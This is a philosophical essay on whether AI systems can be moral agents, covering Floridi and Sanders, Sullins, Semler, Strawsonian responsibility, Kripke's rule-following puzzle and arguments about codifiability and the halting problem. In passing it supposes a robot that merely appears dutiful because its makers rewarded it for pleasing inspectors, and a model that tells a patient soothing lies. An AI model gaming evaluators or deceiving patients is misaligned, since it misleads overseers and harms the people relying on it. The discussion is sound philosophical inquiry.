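Suppose the refund agent really did refuse the refund, and the customer lost money even though her claim was honest. The agent may still have done nothing wrong, because some things that can act, such as lions, can't do wrong. And even if the refusal was wrong, it may not be fair to blame the agent for it.

### Two readings of "acting under moral evaluation"

When philosophers say that a moral agent acts under moral evaluation, they can mean two things. On the *outward* reading, other people can properly judge its acts right or wrong. On the *inward* reading, the agent acts in light of its own judgment of right and wrong. A shop clerk who, out of laziness, refuses to pay an honest customer and doesn't consider fairness acts under moral evaluation only in the outward sense. Her colleague, who pays the same customer because refusing would be unfair, acts under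 it in both senses.

The inward reading is plausible only if it requires the capacity to make moral judgments, rather than its use in every act. If acts were wrong only when the agent had stopped to judge them, the lazy clerk could escape criticism by never thinking about them. People also act against their own moral judgment. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes, because of his upbringing, that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he protects him anyway. Huck is plainly able to make a moral judgment, even though he doesn't follow it.

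Much of the disagreement about machines comes from this ambiguity. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, need only the outward reading, because they defend a "mind-less morality" in which moral agents may lack free will, mental states and responsibility. Himma needs both readings, because he takes being subject to moral standards to mean that they should guide one's behaviour, that others should evaluate it by them, and that one is accountable for it. Véliz (2021) also needs the inward reading, since she denies that algorithms have the understanding that moral responsibility requires. Semler uses the outward reading to define her weaker kind of moral agent, but thinks an agent's acts are open to such judgment only if the agent has the concepts that the inward reading involves.

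### Outcomes, acts and agents

We can call a flood that drowns a village bad without supposing that anyone did wrong. Semler makes the same point by comparing two imaginary worlds. A world of a million happy people is better than one of a million unhappy people, but only an agent's act of bringing about the worse world could be *wrong*. She also sets aside the sense in which a malfunctioning computer does the wrong thing, which means only that it departs from its function.

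Judging an act to be wrong also differs from blaming the agent. In one of Semler's examples, someone coerces Kanav into stealing his coworker's dog. The theft is still wrong, but it would be reasonable not to hold him responsible. The table shows how the three kinds of judgment apply to the five cases.

| Case | The outcome | The act | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toddler bites a playmate | Bad | Not wrong for Semler; in Haksar's weak sense, he ought not to do it | Not to blame |
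| A psychopath cheats a friend | Bad | Wrong | Not fully to blame, if he cannot respond to moral reasons |
| The care robot forces medicine on a resident | Bad | Wrong only if the robot acts and more besides | Doubtful; its makers and operators may be to blame |
| The refund agent rejects an honest claim | Bad | As for the robot | As for the robot |
| The company keeps selling dangerous heaters | Bad | Wrong, if the company is an agent with moral concepts | To blame, if it also has the capacities that responsibility needs |

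We judge the outcome the same way in every row, and we would do so even if a falling roof tile had caused it. Anyone who counts the robot or the refund agent as a moral agent has to show that we can judge more than the damage. Floridi and Sanders think surprisingly little is needed to show this.

### The minimal view

On their view, we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a *level of abstraction*, the set of observable features we choose to consider. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, a later and fuller statement of the view, begins at a very high level of abstraction, where any system that produces an effect on its surroundings is an agent. At this level, an earthquake and a woman called Alice both count as agents. To exclude earthquakes, he adds three criteria. A system is *interactive* if it and its environment can act on each other. It is *autonomous* if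 it can change its own state without direct outside prompting. It is *adaptable* if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn.

Floridi applies the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability to what a video camera might record in 30 seconds. A postbox is only interactive, a pendulum is only autonomous, a thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, and Alice meets all three criteria.

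His best example of how the level matters is Menace, a device made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each of its 304 boxes represents a position it can face and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After each game, the operator removes beads for moves that led to defeat and adds beads for moves that led to a draw or a win, until Menace never loses. An observer sees no learning in a single game, but over a whole tournament sees Menace's way of choosing moves change, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes and reads the instructions sees only a fixed procedure for updating the beads, so at that level Menace isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

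For Floridi, an agent need only be capable of "morally qualifiable" actions to be a moral agent, and an action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil. (In the book, he explains evil as an increase in "metaphysical entropy", the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists, but his account of moral agency would work equally well with ordinary harm.) He imagines two entities in a hospital, H and W, one human and the other artificial. Both monitor patients, make decisions and revise their methods in light of past results. H kills a patient and W cures her. If we can't tell from what we observe which is human, Floridi thinks we should accept that both are moral agents.

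Finally, he treats goodness as staying within a limit. A spam filter is morally good if it misfiles no more than a certain percentage of messages, and morally bad if it misfiles more. People set that limit for the filter, using their own ethical judgment.

### Does it admit too much?

The obvious objection is that this view counts far too many things as moral agents. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, point out that the definition already covers programs that recommend videos and learn from users' clicks, though they take no side on whether it should. Floridi himself includes search-and-rescue dogs. Semler argues that if causing a bad outcome were enough, a patch of ice would be a moral agent whenever somebody slipped on it. Floridi's three criteria exclude the ice but not a lion, even though a lion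 has no notion of wrongness.

The hospital example has a related weakness. Suppose one doctor gives a fatal dose out of malice and another gives it because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle. A camera would record the same movements, but we judge the two acts differently, so a level of abstraction that omits the doctors' reasons omits something that moral evaluation needs. Floridi replies that we have no privileged access to anyone's intentions. That's true, but juries often infer intentions from evidence, and the previous section described ways to do something similar for machines.

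In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use the method of levels to argue against Floridi that, at the designer's level, such a system is not a moral agent and the designer remains responsible for it. Floridi answers that if tracing behaviour to its source in this way defeated moral agency, neuroscience might one day show that no human being is a moral agent either. His warning against treating every discovery about a mechanism as a refutation is fair, but whether Menace counts as a moral agent still depends on who is looking. The same is true of the refund agent if its underlying model stays fixed after training. A customer sees it change its approach during the conversation, while an engineer sees a fixed program receiving more text. Floridi holds that we choose a level for a purpose and have to justify that purpose, but it would be strange if whether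 the customer was wronged depended on why someone was describing the case.

Floridi and Sanders put the most weight on their reply to the objection that an artificial agent can't be a moral agent because nobody can sensibly praise or blame it. Floridi concedes that blaming it would be ridiculous, but he separates *accountability* from *responsibility*. An agent is accountable for a moral good or evil if it is the source of it. To be responsible as well, it must have the right intentional states. Parents judge what small children do before the children are responsible for anything. Oedipus was the source of evils for which he was not responsible, since he tried not to kill his father and didn't mean to marry his mother.

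Some of Floridi's examples are weaker than others. As Semler observes, Oedipus plausibly has the capacity for responsibility, which makes him a responsible agent with an excuse rather than a lesser kind of agent. Floridi also says that parents may be responsible, though not accountable, for a grown-up son's conduct, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can be responsible without being accountable. Still, he is right that moral judgment involves more than assigning blame.

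Being the source of a harm may not be enough to make something a moral agent. Floridi proposes that we deal with bad artificial agents by modifying, disconnecting or deleting them, and he compares this to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood, which doesn't punish the river. If we treat software as we treat the river, calling it a moral agent adds very little. Floridi's practical motive for doing so is that teams build software from many components, so it can be hard to find a person accountable for what it does. But we can identify a program as the source of a harm without calling it a moral agent. Brey suggests calling such things "moral factors" to acknowledge their moral importance without implying that they can do wrong.

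### Sullins' three requirements

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders but requires more. His first requirement is autonomy in the engineer's sense, that no other agent directly controls the robot. This excludes remotely operated machines such as the Mars rovers. The second is that the robot's behaviour is so complex that we must explain it by an intention to do good or harm. The third is that we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. If several machines work together, the same three requirements apply to the group.

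Sullins would count a robot nurse as a moral agent if it ran without an operator, seemed to act deliberately and behaved as though it believed it had a duty to care for its patients. Its beliefs could be merely apparent, since he thinks we can't prove that humans have intentions in the strongest sense either. He doesn't require free will, because upbringing and culture shape people much as a program shapes a robot. In 2006 he thought such a nurse was some way off, and he recommended treating less capable robots like guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to their owners and operators.

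Sullins' third requirement improves on the minimal view. A spam filter can do harm, but we can explain why it deleted an email without crediting it with a sense of duty. Sullins' guide dog is a better candidate, since we praise both the dog and its trainer. However, his second requirement relies on the strict test for intentions that Semler rejected, so a robot could lose its status merely because its engineers came to understand it better. And because Sullins requires only apparent beliefs, his account satisfies the inward reading only in appearance. For example, a robot might behave exactly like a dutiful nurse because its makers rewarded it for pleasing inspectors.

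### Semler's two kinds of moral agent

Semler agrees with Floridi and Sanders that an act can be wrong even if its agent isn't fit for blame, but she disagrees about what makes it wrong. On her account, a deontic moral agent needs the capacity for intentional action and some moral concepts. A responsible moral agent also needs responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. These two additions correspond to the two traditional conditions on responsibility, which are control over what one does and awareness of what one is doing and why it matters. She regards all four capacities as necessary but does not claim they are sufficient.

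Semler's argument begins with cases like Kanav's. Since a particular act can be wrong without being blameworthy, she infers that there could be agents whose wrong acts are *never* blameworthy. An opponent might object that Kanav's act is wrong only because he is in general a responsible adult, whom the coercion excuses. Semler finds it implausible that an act should require a more sophisticated capacity that the agent isn't exercising. On her view, Kanav has both sets of capacities but acts on this occasion purely as a deontic agent.

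That reply is not decisive, because some acts depend on capacities that the agent isn't using at the time. Only someone who can make promises can break one, even though breaking one by oversleeping doesn't use that ability. Better evidence comes from agents who lack the capacity for responsibility altogether. One of Semler's examples is Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, a man with a cognitive impairment who kills animals and eventually a person. Lennie doesn't mean to kill, though, and that might excuse anyone, so the child who punches a classmate is a stronger case. Two adults who will never meet her can agree that the punch was wrong. They aren't trying to educate her, and they mean that her punch was wrong, not merely that it would have been if she were an adult.

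One might instead call the child a *partly* responsible agent. Semler accepts that responsibility comes in degrees, but denies that an agent can be partly a proper subject of moral evaluation. She allows for borderline cases, as one would expect if children acquire moral concepts gradually.

The requirement of moral concepts is harder to defend than the distinction itself. Semler argues that it would be unfair to hold agents to moral standards if they had no concepts for understanding them. But fairness seems to bear on blame more than on wrongness. It would be unfair to blame Kanav, but his act is still wrong. If unfairness did prevent an act from being wrong, the psychopath's acts might not be wrong either. Semler's best answer is probably that a moral requirement is a demand on someone who could recognise it as one, which the psychopath can do and the toddler can't. In that case, the outward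 reading depends on the inward one, at least as a capacity.

Semler's verdict on Huck is also open to doubt. She agrees with the philosopher Nomy Arpaly that he responds to the features that make protecting Jim right, but denies that he deserves praise, because he lacks moral understanding, as one might expect of a teenager. Yet a grown man with Huck's upbringing might do the same, and many people would admire him for it. So either an agent can have moral understanding it can't put into words, or it can deserve praise without having moral understanding.

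The distinction helps in thinking about *responsibility gaps*. List defines a gap as arising when an agent that can't be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human would have been responsible for doing the same thing. Semler imagines a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security. If the giraffe makes off with the money, the manager has done wrong but the giraffe has not, so there is no further wrong that somebody ought to answer for. If an official puts a child in charge of welfare benefits and the child distributes them unfairly, the child has also done wrong. The official is responsible for the appointment, but nobody is responsible for the unfair distribution.

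It follows that a care robot with moral concepts but no moral understanding could create a responsibility gap that a cruder robot would not. The family of an injured resident may think this difference doesn't matter, since a human carer in either robot's place would have had to answer for the injury. List's definition can count both cases as gaps, and Semler accepts that there may be good reason to worry about automated decisions even where she finds no genuine gap.

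### Resentment, gratitude and the kinds of responsibility

In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through the ways people respond to one another, observing that we resent ill will and feel grateful for good will. Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that, on this view, a morally responsible agent is a fitting target of such responses. In the most basic terms, the agent is a fitting target because it can meet society's basic demands and expectations.

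Strawson's account of when we withdraw resentment reflects the difference between judging acts and judging agents. According to The Open University's teaching material on his essay, we sometimes excuse the action but not the agent, for example when someone didn't know what they were doing. We sometimes excuse an agent who is generally responsible but was temporarily not themselves. We also sometimes excuse people because of who or how they are, such as children or addicts. We take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards this last group, treating them as people to manage, cure or train. Floridi's proposals for dealing with bad software are a pure case of this attitude.

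People often blame things that are not fitting targets of blame. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) drew on 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour and cultural context, among other factors, can lead people to perceive machines as moral agents. They treat blame as one possible sign of this perception. These findings help explain why people blame machines, but they don't establish whether the machines deserve it. Gogoshin goes further than most Strawsonians, arguing that our responsibility practices track only behaviour, so a robot that reliably kept moral rules could be responsible.

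Gary Watson distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, *attributability* and *accountability*. As Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on her because of it. Watson's accountability is much stronger than Floridi's, which requires only that an agent be the source of something good or evil. David Shoemaker adds a third kind, *answerability*. As Gogoshin summarises him, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability its evaluative judgments, and accountability its regard for others.

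On these divisions, the psychopath's cheating may express his character and his judgment about what is worth doing, but he is not accountable in Shoemaker's sense if he is incapable of regard for others. The heater company may be answerable because it can give the reasons its board relied on, but whether it can take part in moral address is a separate question. The refund agent also gives reasons when a customer asks, but it is answerable only if those reasons reflect the judgments that led to the refusal. A fluent explanation composed afterwards is poor evidence that they do.

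Some philosophers hold that answerability is the only kind of responsibility. Semler does not need to take a side on this. She allows that attributability or answerability might apply to merely deontic agents, but her distinction concerns the status of their acts, whereas Watson and Shoemaker describe ways of responding to the agent.

### Condition or consequence?

On the outward reading, being open to moral evaluation is necessary for full moral agency, but only trivially. Nobody could be fit for praise and blame if none of their acts could be right or wrong. Being open to evaluation is like being eligible to vote. Every lawful voter is eligible, but eligibility is the status that age and citizenship confer, not a third qualification.

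The usual test for a condition supports the same conclusion. We would need to imagine a being that had intentions, moral concepts, responsiveness to reasons and everything else a competent adult has, but whose acts nobody could properly judge. It is hard to see what could make judging them improper. If the care robot's acts are not open to moral evaluation, that must be because the robot lacks something else, and the argument should be about what it lacks.

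A Strawsonian might reply that the practice of holding people responsible is basic, and that no deeper fact determines whether it is correct. But participants in the practice treat adults and small children differently, and they defend this by citing what children can't yet understand or control. Even if the practice determines which capacities matter, an agent still has to have them.

The inward reading describes a substantive condition, because an agent could have many other capacities and still lack the capacity to judge its own conduct. The lion is probably such an agent. The care robot might be one too, even if it weighs a resident's refusal against the danger of a missed dose. Its designers could have labelled a quantity in its calculation "wrongness" without giving the robot any grasp of a standard that its acts might fail to meet.

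## Following a moral rule and merely conforming to it

Philosophers distinguish *conforming* to a rule from *following* it. An agent conforms if it behaves as the rule demands, for whatever reason. It follows the rule if it behaves that way because it grasps the rule and treats it as a standard. A number labelled "wrongness" could stop a care robot from ever forcing medicine on anyone, but if the robot had no idea that it was keeping a rule, it would only be conforming. Boghossian (2005), in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, quotes a definition of rule-following from Pettit that requires the conformity to be intentional, meaning that the agent's beliefs and desires must explain it in the appropriate way.

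### One rule, three systems

Suppose a hospital wants every system that talks to patients to keep the rule "do not deceive a patient". The first system is a word filter that blocks any message containing a phrase on a list, such as "guaranteed cure". The second is a model trained on thousands of conversations that staff had marked as honest or deceptive, and it rarely produces deceptive ones. The third is an agent that meets a case nobody foresaw. A consultant asks it to draw a patient a chart of her kidney function, with the scale stretched so that a steep decline looks flat. Although every figure on the chart would be correct, the agent declines and explains that the patient would believe she was stable and might refuse treatment because of it.

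All three systems might ordinarily send the same messages. The filter merely conforms to the rule, and it would let through the lie "your scan was clear" because none of those words is on its list. The third system at least appears to follow the rule. The trained model is harder to classify because it may have learned something that usually accompanies honesty, such as cautious wording.

Boghossian points out that we can judge someone by a rule he isn't following. A person who throws away a charity's envelope unopened is open to moral assessment whether he likes it or not. When an agent follows a rule, we can also assess it against a commitment it has accepted. A gambler who bets on red because black has come up five times is reasoning badly but applying his own rule correctly. We can therefore judge the hospital's systems by the rule against deception, but that doesn't show that any of them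 has adopted it.

### Plus and quus

In 1982, Saul Kripke published a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules that makes it puzzling how anyone follows a rule at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains his central example. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

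- if x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y;
- otherwise, x quus y = 5.

If you meant quus, and you intend to go on using the word as before, you should answer 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. The sceptic grants you a perfect memory and complete knowledge of your own mind and behaviour, and asks which fact makes it true that you meant plus. You might reply that you learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction in the same way. Kripke calls the suggestion crazy. Since it isn't logically impossible, though, some fact about you ought to rule it out, and he argues that the obvious candidates all fail. (He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* caution that he did not endorse it.)

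The same puzzle arises for moral rules. Let *quonesty* be the rule that you must not deceive a patient unless the patient is over 110, in which case you must say whatever is most soothing. If the hospital has never treated anyone over 110, every honest message it has sent also fits quonesty. A longer record would rule out quonesty, but indefinitely many other rules would still match honesty in every past case and differ from it in the next, so finite behaviour never settles which moral rule an agent is following.

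The same is true of a nurse with forty years of spotless service, so the puzzle is not specific to machines. Something besides her record must make it true that she follows the rule of honesty. It must determine the right answer in cases that haven't arisen and, on most readings of Kripke, also explain why she *should* give that answer, not merely let us predict that she will.

### What the agent would do

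One natural answer is that you meant plus because you were disposed to give the sum, even for numbers nobody had asked you about. Kripke's sceptic raises three problems for this answer. One is that your dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so large that you would die before you grasped them. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian objected that the glass would still be the same sort of thing on Alpha Centauri, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. You could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this doesn't mean you now have the potential to become world champion.

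Another problem is how to account for error. Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she got the sum wrong, but if she means whatever function she is disposed to compute, she gave the right answer to a different question. The third problem is that a disposition concerns what someone will say rather than what she ought to say under a rule.

Engineers can examine a machine's dispositions more easily than a person's. They can test a trained model for quonesty by inventing a 112-year-old patient and seeing what the model tells her, though this would not test for every other deviant rule. If the model tells her a soothing lie, it may have been following the rule of honesty and made a mistake, or it may have applied quonesty correctly. Its makers will call the lie a malfunction because they intended the model to be honest. But then their intention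 determines which rule counts, and the model has merely failed to conform to their rule.

*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual view of when a physical device counts as computing a function can meet Kripke's criticisms without circularity. Even if that is right, computing a function isn't enough for following a rule, since a pocket calculator computes sums without trying to get them right.

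David Lewis thought that plus has an advantage over quus because adding is a matter of going on in the same way, while quus contains an extra clause. This is less helpful in ethics, where the correct rule may well contain exceptions. For example, a patient may agree to join a trial in which nobody tells her whether her pill is a placebo. A rule of honesty that allows for this is more complicated than one that doesn't, but it is probably better.

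### Correction by other people

Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about the individual that determines what they mean. On this view, we can say that someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with the community's often enough and their mistakes are not bizarre. Talking this way is useful. For example, someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way she does.

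*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) makes the related argument that only the human side of a conversation with a language model enforces standards of correctness or bears responsibility. On this account, undertaking a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw entitlements they gave you. No test of ability could show that a model has such a place, because the place is a position rather than an ability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system one.

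This position makes a machine's status depend heavily on how we treat it. Suppose the hospital began to challenge the third system's judgments, and the system defended or withdrew them and lost duties when it was wrong. If the system would then be following rules, the hospital could have made it a rule-follower just by changing hospital procedures. Otherwise, the system would still lack something that a new nurse has, so the position would be incomplete and we would need to know what is missing.

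Agreement is also an unreliable guide to what moral rules require. If everyone else on a ward tells dying patients comforting lies, a nurse who refuses departs from her community's practice but follows the rule against deceiving patients. Her colleagues might help determine what the word "deceive" means, but they can't make their lies honest by agreeing to tell them.

The community answer works better for a company, since a company already contains a community. Its written policy against misleading customers is as open to reinterpretation as any other text, but managers give it a settled use by training staff in it, hearing complaints and reversing bad decisions.

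Even a perfectly clear policy does not apply itself, as Boghossian shows with the rule "answer any email immediately upon receipt". To act on it, I have to notice that this is an email I have just received and conclude that I must answer it. That step relies on a rule of inference: from "if C, do A" and "C", conclude "do A". If I could follow this rule only by forming another intention, to apply it whenever its conditions hold, I would need a further inference to act on that intention, and so on without end. (Lewis Carroll made a similar point in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise.)

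The heater company's board could get stuck in this way, since its majority accepted the premises for acting but rejected the conclusion. The board might adopt a policy of accepting whatever follows from its judgments, but the directors could vote for that policy and still reject the conclusion. Adding more rules can't solve this, because at some point the company has to draw the inference itself.

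### Pettit's account

Pettit used to hold that the rule someone follows is the one that matches her inclinations under favourable conditions. Boghossian objected that this is circular, because what counts as favourable depends on the rule. For example, we see the shape of a large object best from a distance and its texture best from close up, so we can't say where the observer should stand until we know which property she is trying to judge.

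In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) imagines creatures much like us who have no rules, and asks what would lead them to develop some. He describes three steps, the first of which is *sensitisation*. A pigeon can learn to peck for food at triangular doors, whatever their colour, and an engineer could build a robot that does the same. Pettit credits both with beliefs about which doors are triangular, but neither follows a rule. The pigeon's brain represents triangularity, but the pigeon can't attend to that property apart from the doors and try to judge it correctly.

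The second step, *identification*, comes from joint action. People who set out together to gather a certain kind of plant have to think about the kind itself, not only the plant in front of them. The third step is *triangulation*. Because people teach and learn from one another, they come to assume that if two of them classify something differently, at least one is mistaken.

A sceptic could still ask why these people are attending to triangularity and not to some quus-like relative of it, and Pettit mentions a suspicion that accounts like his presuppose the rule-following they try to explain. But his account still helps us distinguish the three hospital systems. The filter does less than the pigeon, since it responds only to a list of words. The trained model is like the pigeon if its training has merely made it sensitive to deceptive wording. Its ability to define "deception" on request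 is weak evidence of anything more, because it might never apply the definition to its own replies. The third system is following the rule if it checked the chart *for* deceptiveness and would take a colleague's disagreement as a sign that one of them had made a mistake.

The heater company need not check every sentence its sales staff write to follow its policy. Pettit compares habit to a herd of cattle. A cowboy who rides behind the herd singing is in control of it if he would notice an animal straying and turn it back. Pettit calls this *standby* control, and some companies have it. The heater company's sales staff work mostly by habit, but the company still follows its policy if a misleading leaflet would provoke a complaint, the complaint would reach someone with authority, and that person would withdraw the leaflet because it was misleading. If complaints go to an inbox that nobody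 reads, the company has the policy but does not follow it.

Boghossian no longer thinks that all rule-following must be intentional. People seem to follow rules of grammar that linguists have spent years trying to state. He may be right about grammar, and if so, a language model might follow those rules without intending to. But moral rules are different if the point of calling someone a full moral agent is that she can answer for breaking them. It would be odd to demand an answer from someone who could not recognise that she had broken a rule.

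### What grasping a moral rule involves

To follow the rule against deceiving patients, an agent needs the concept of deception and some concept of wrongness. Semler suggests that having a concept involves being able to recombine it freely with others. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. An agent that can judge that doctors must not deceive patients, but cannot understand the thought that a patient has deceived a doctor, probably lacks the concept of deception. Semler adds that an agent with moral concepts can at least tell moral norms from conventional ones. If a hospital required its staff to wear blue and forbade them to lie, an agent that saw no difference between these rules except the penalties would not meet this condition.

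The agent also has to see which facts make the rule relevant. This is a separate skill. As Semler notes, a person might know that causing pain counts against an act and yet be bad at reading pain in people's faces. In a company, different departments may have the two kinds of knowledge. The engineers know that the heater overheats and the lawyers know the rule about dangerous products, but the company fails to apply the rule because nobody puts the two together.

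Finally, there is moral understanding. Semler borrows an account of it from the philosopher Alison Hills, on which understanding why something is so consists of six abilities. Suppose it is wrong to show the patient the stretched chart because it would lead her to decide about treatment on the basis of a false belief. Someone who understands this can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
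2. explain why in her own words;
3. conclude from the reason that showing the chart is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case from a similar reason;
5. give the right reason when told that showing the chart is wrong;
6. give the right reason when told that the similar act is wrong.

A trainee who avoids stretched charts because her supervisor told her to may know that using them is wrong without having most of these abilities. Semler thinks Hills's account is more realistic than that of Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor, who require a holistic and "richly embodied" understanding of moral life. Most people would probably not meet that requirement, and philosophers might not either.

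Some of the six abilities are more informative about a language model than others. Ability 2 may not be very informative, because a model can explain why an act is wrong by drawing on the many explanations people have written. Ability 4 is more informative when the similar case is really new, and even more so when the model has to act on its conclusion. The hospital's third system is impressive mainly because it declined to draw the chart. Its explanation helps us see what it was responding to.

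### Whether morality fits into rules

A woman with dementia asks her nurse every morning where her husband is. He died years ago. If the nurse applies the rule against deception strictly, the woman learns of his death again every day. John McDowell argued in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, will run into cases like this, where applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles are part of moral judgment at all.

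Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have used this idea against autonomous weapons. Their argument appears in outline in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can reduce moral judgment to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. A machine can exercise moral judgment only by applying such a list.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgment.

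They mean this objection to hold in principle, for every future machine. They cite several accounts of what moral judgment might need in place of a code, including practical wisdom, phenomenal consciousness and the ability to bring one's principles and intuitions into balance. They argue that a programmed robot could have none of these. They devote most of their argument to the first premise and comparatively little to the second.

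Premise 2 is the weaker one. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment*, describe two ways of building a moral machine. In the *top-down* approach, engineers encode the rules before the machine starts work. In the *bottom-up* approach, the machine learns from its environment which features of a situation matter morally. Premise 2 fits the top-down approach, but nobody gives a bottom-up system a list of moral principles. The blogger objects that its programmers tell it how to learn from examples, not what to conclude about them. Semler replies similarly to Purves and his co-authors. If codifiability is the problem, it comes from how engineers program some machines, and a machine that deliberates much as people do would avoid it.

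A defender of the argument could answer that a trained network still follows rules, because it multiplies and adds numbers exactly as its program requires. But these are rules in a different sense. They describe how the network works, much as natural laws describe how a nurse's neurons work, and neither is a moral code that someone could read and apply. McDowell argued that no code can replace moral sensitivity. Excluding learning machines would require the much stronger claim that no computation can produce moral sensitivity, which cases like the woman with dementia do not support.

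Learning brings back Kripke's puzzle. The staff who marked the training conversations gave the model a finite set of examples, and these fit both honesty and quonesty. Vishwanath and Slavkovik make the practical point that we have no control over what a bottom-up system learns. So even if a model learned from good examples, we can't infer that it learned the rule its teachers had in mind.

If McDowell is right about codes, a good nurse isn't working through one either, so moral agency can't require following a complete set of moral rules. If Dancy is right, even "do not deceive a patient" is only a rough guide. A more plausible condition is that an agent be guided by moral standards it grasps, including standards that nobody has put into words.

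Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, draws a more cautious conclusion about weapons. He argues that following the laws of war is far more demanding than it looks, because the rules are of different kinds, their meaning varies, and applying them requires what he calls global reasoning. He treats these difficulties as problems for engineers to research, not as proof that the engineers must fail.

### The argument from the halting problem

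Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues against the bottom-up machines that escape the previous argument. He relies on Alan Turing's theorem that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. To see why, suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to determine whether that program would stop if run on its own text. If H's output is "stops", D runs for ever, and if H's output is "runs for ever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if H's output is that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

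Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. It has locked on to an air base when civilians gather beside the target. The drone must work out whether striking is still consistent with its commitments. If the calculation never ends, the drone will strike without having decided to. Passamonti argues that, by Turing's theorem, no "Moral Checking Machine" could determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. Since he thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, he concludes that the drone isn't one.

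The theorem does not support this conclusion. It rules out a checker that can determine whether *any* given program stops, but engineers can often prove that a particular program does. A program with a built-in time limit always stops, and engineers could design the drone to abort the strike if it hasn't reached a verdict within two seconds. Passamonti might object that aborting by default is not a decision. But a pilot who resolves beforehand not to fire when in doubt is exercising moral judgment, and a drone that could adopt such a policy for itself would be doing something similar. If its designers imposed the policy, the drone may not deserve the credit, but Turing's theorem is not the reason.

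An agent may be able to decide even if others cannot predict that it will. Nobody can guarantee that a given surgeon will never freeze during an operation, yet most surgeons are moral agents.

The requirement to decide in all circumstances would exclude humans too. Passamonti says that a human operator in the drone's situation would always decide on an action, even if only to carry on, but he does not argue for this. People sometimes panic, faint or hesitate until it is too late. If human thought is a kind of computation, the theorem applies to us as much as to the drone, and if it isn't, there is still no guarantee that we will always decide. A moral agent needs the capacity to make moral decisions, but it can have that capacity without exercising it every time.

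The theorem also doesn't distinguish learned programs from written ones. Passamonti singles out bottom-up machines because their knowledge is inscrutable, and leaves open how far his argument applies to machines that follow programmed principles. Inscrutability is a good reason not to arm a drone with missiles, but it isn't a reason to deny that the drone can judge, since people can judge and their brains are fairly inscrutable too.

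### Whether conformity is enough

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser discuss a version of the objection that if a machine reliably did what morality demands, it wouldn't matter whether it was *following* the rules. Philosophical Disquisitions gives a numerical example. A soldier with sound moral judgment is slow and misreads the battlefield, so he picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while an autonomous weapon with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Many people would choose to send the weapon, and they may be right. But they can make that choice without thinking that the weapon is a moral agent, just as they can prefer a seat belt to a careful driver's promise without thinking that the seat belt is one.

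Gogoshin makes the more radical claim that reliable conformity is enough for *responsible* agency. She starts from how blame works. Suppose a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house so he can watch the end of a match, and the friend resents him. The resentment gives the man a reason to keep his promises, namely that breaking them leads to unpleasantness, but that isn't what made breaking this one wrong. To respond to this reason, he only needs to be sensitive to disapproval. Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise train people to behave well without directly making them more responsive to moral reasons, and that in this respect we are programming one another.

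Gogoshin adds that we can't see anyone's reasons. We seldom ask people why they did the right thing, and when we ask wrongdoers to explain themselves, they often make up a reason afterwards. So the standard we actually apply is the capacity to conform reliably to moral norms, and a robot could meet it. She accepts that there is a higher kind of agency, moral autonomy, which she links to Kant and which involves acting for moral reasons. She doubts that robots will have it, but she thinks many adults we hold responsible may lack it too. She also concedes that a robot could not feel guilt, but argues that someone can be blameworthy even when blaming them would be pointless.

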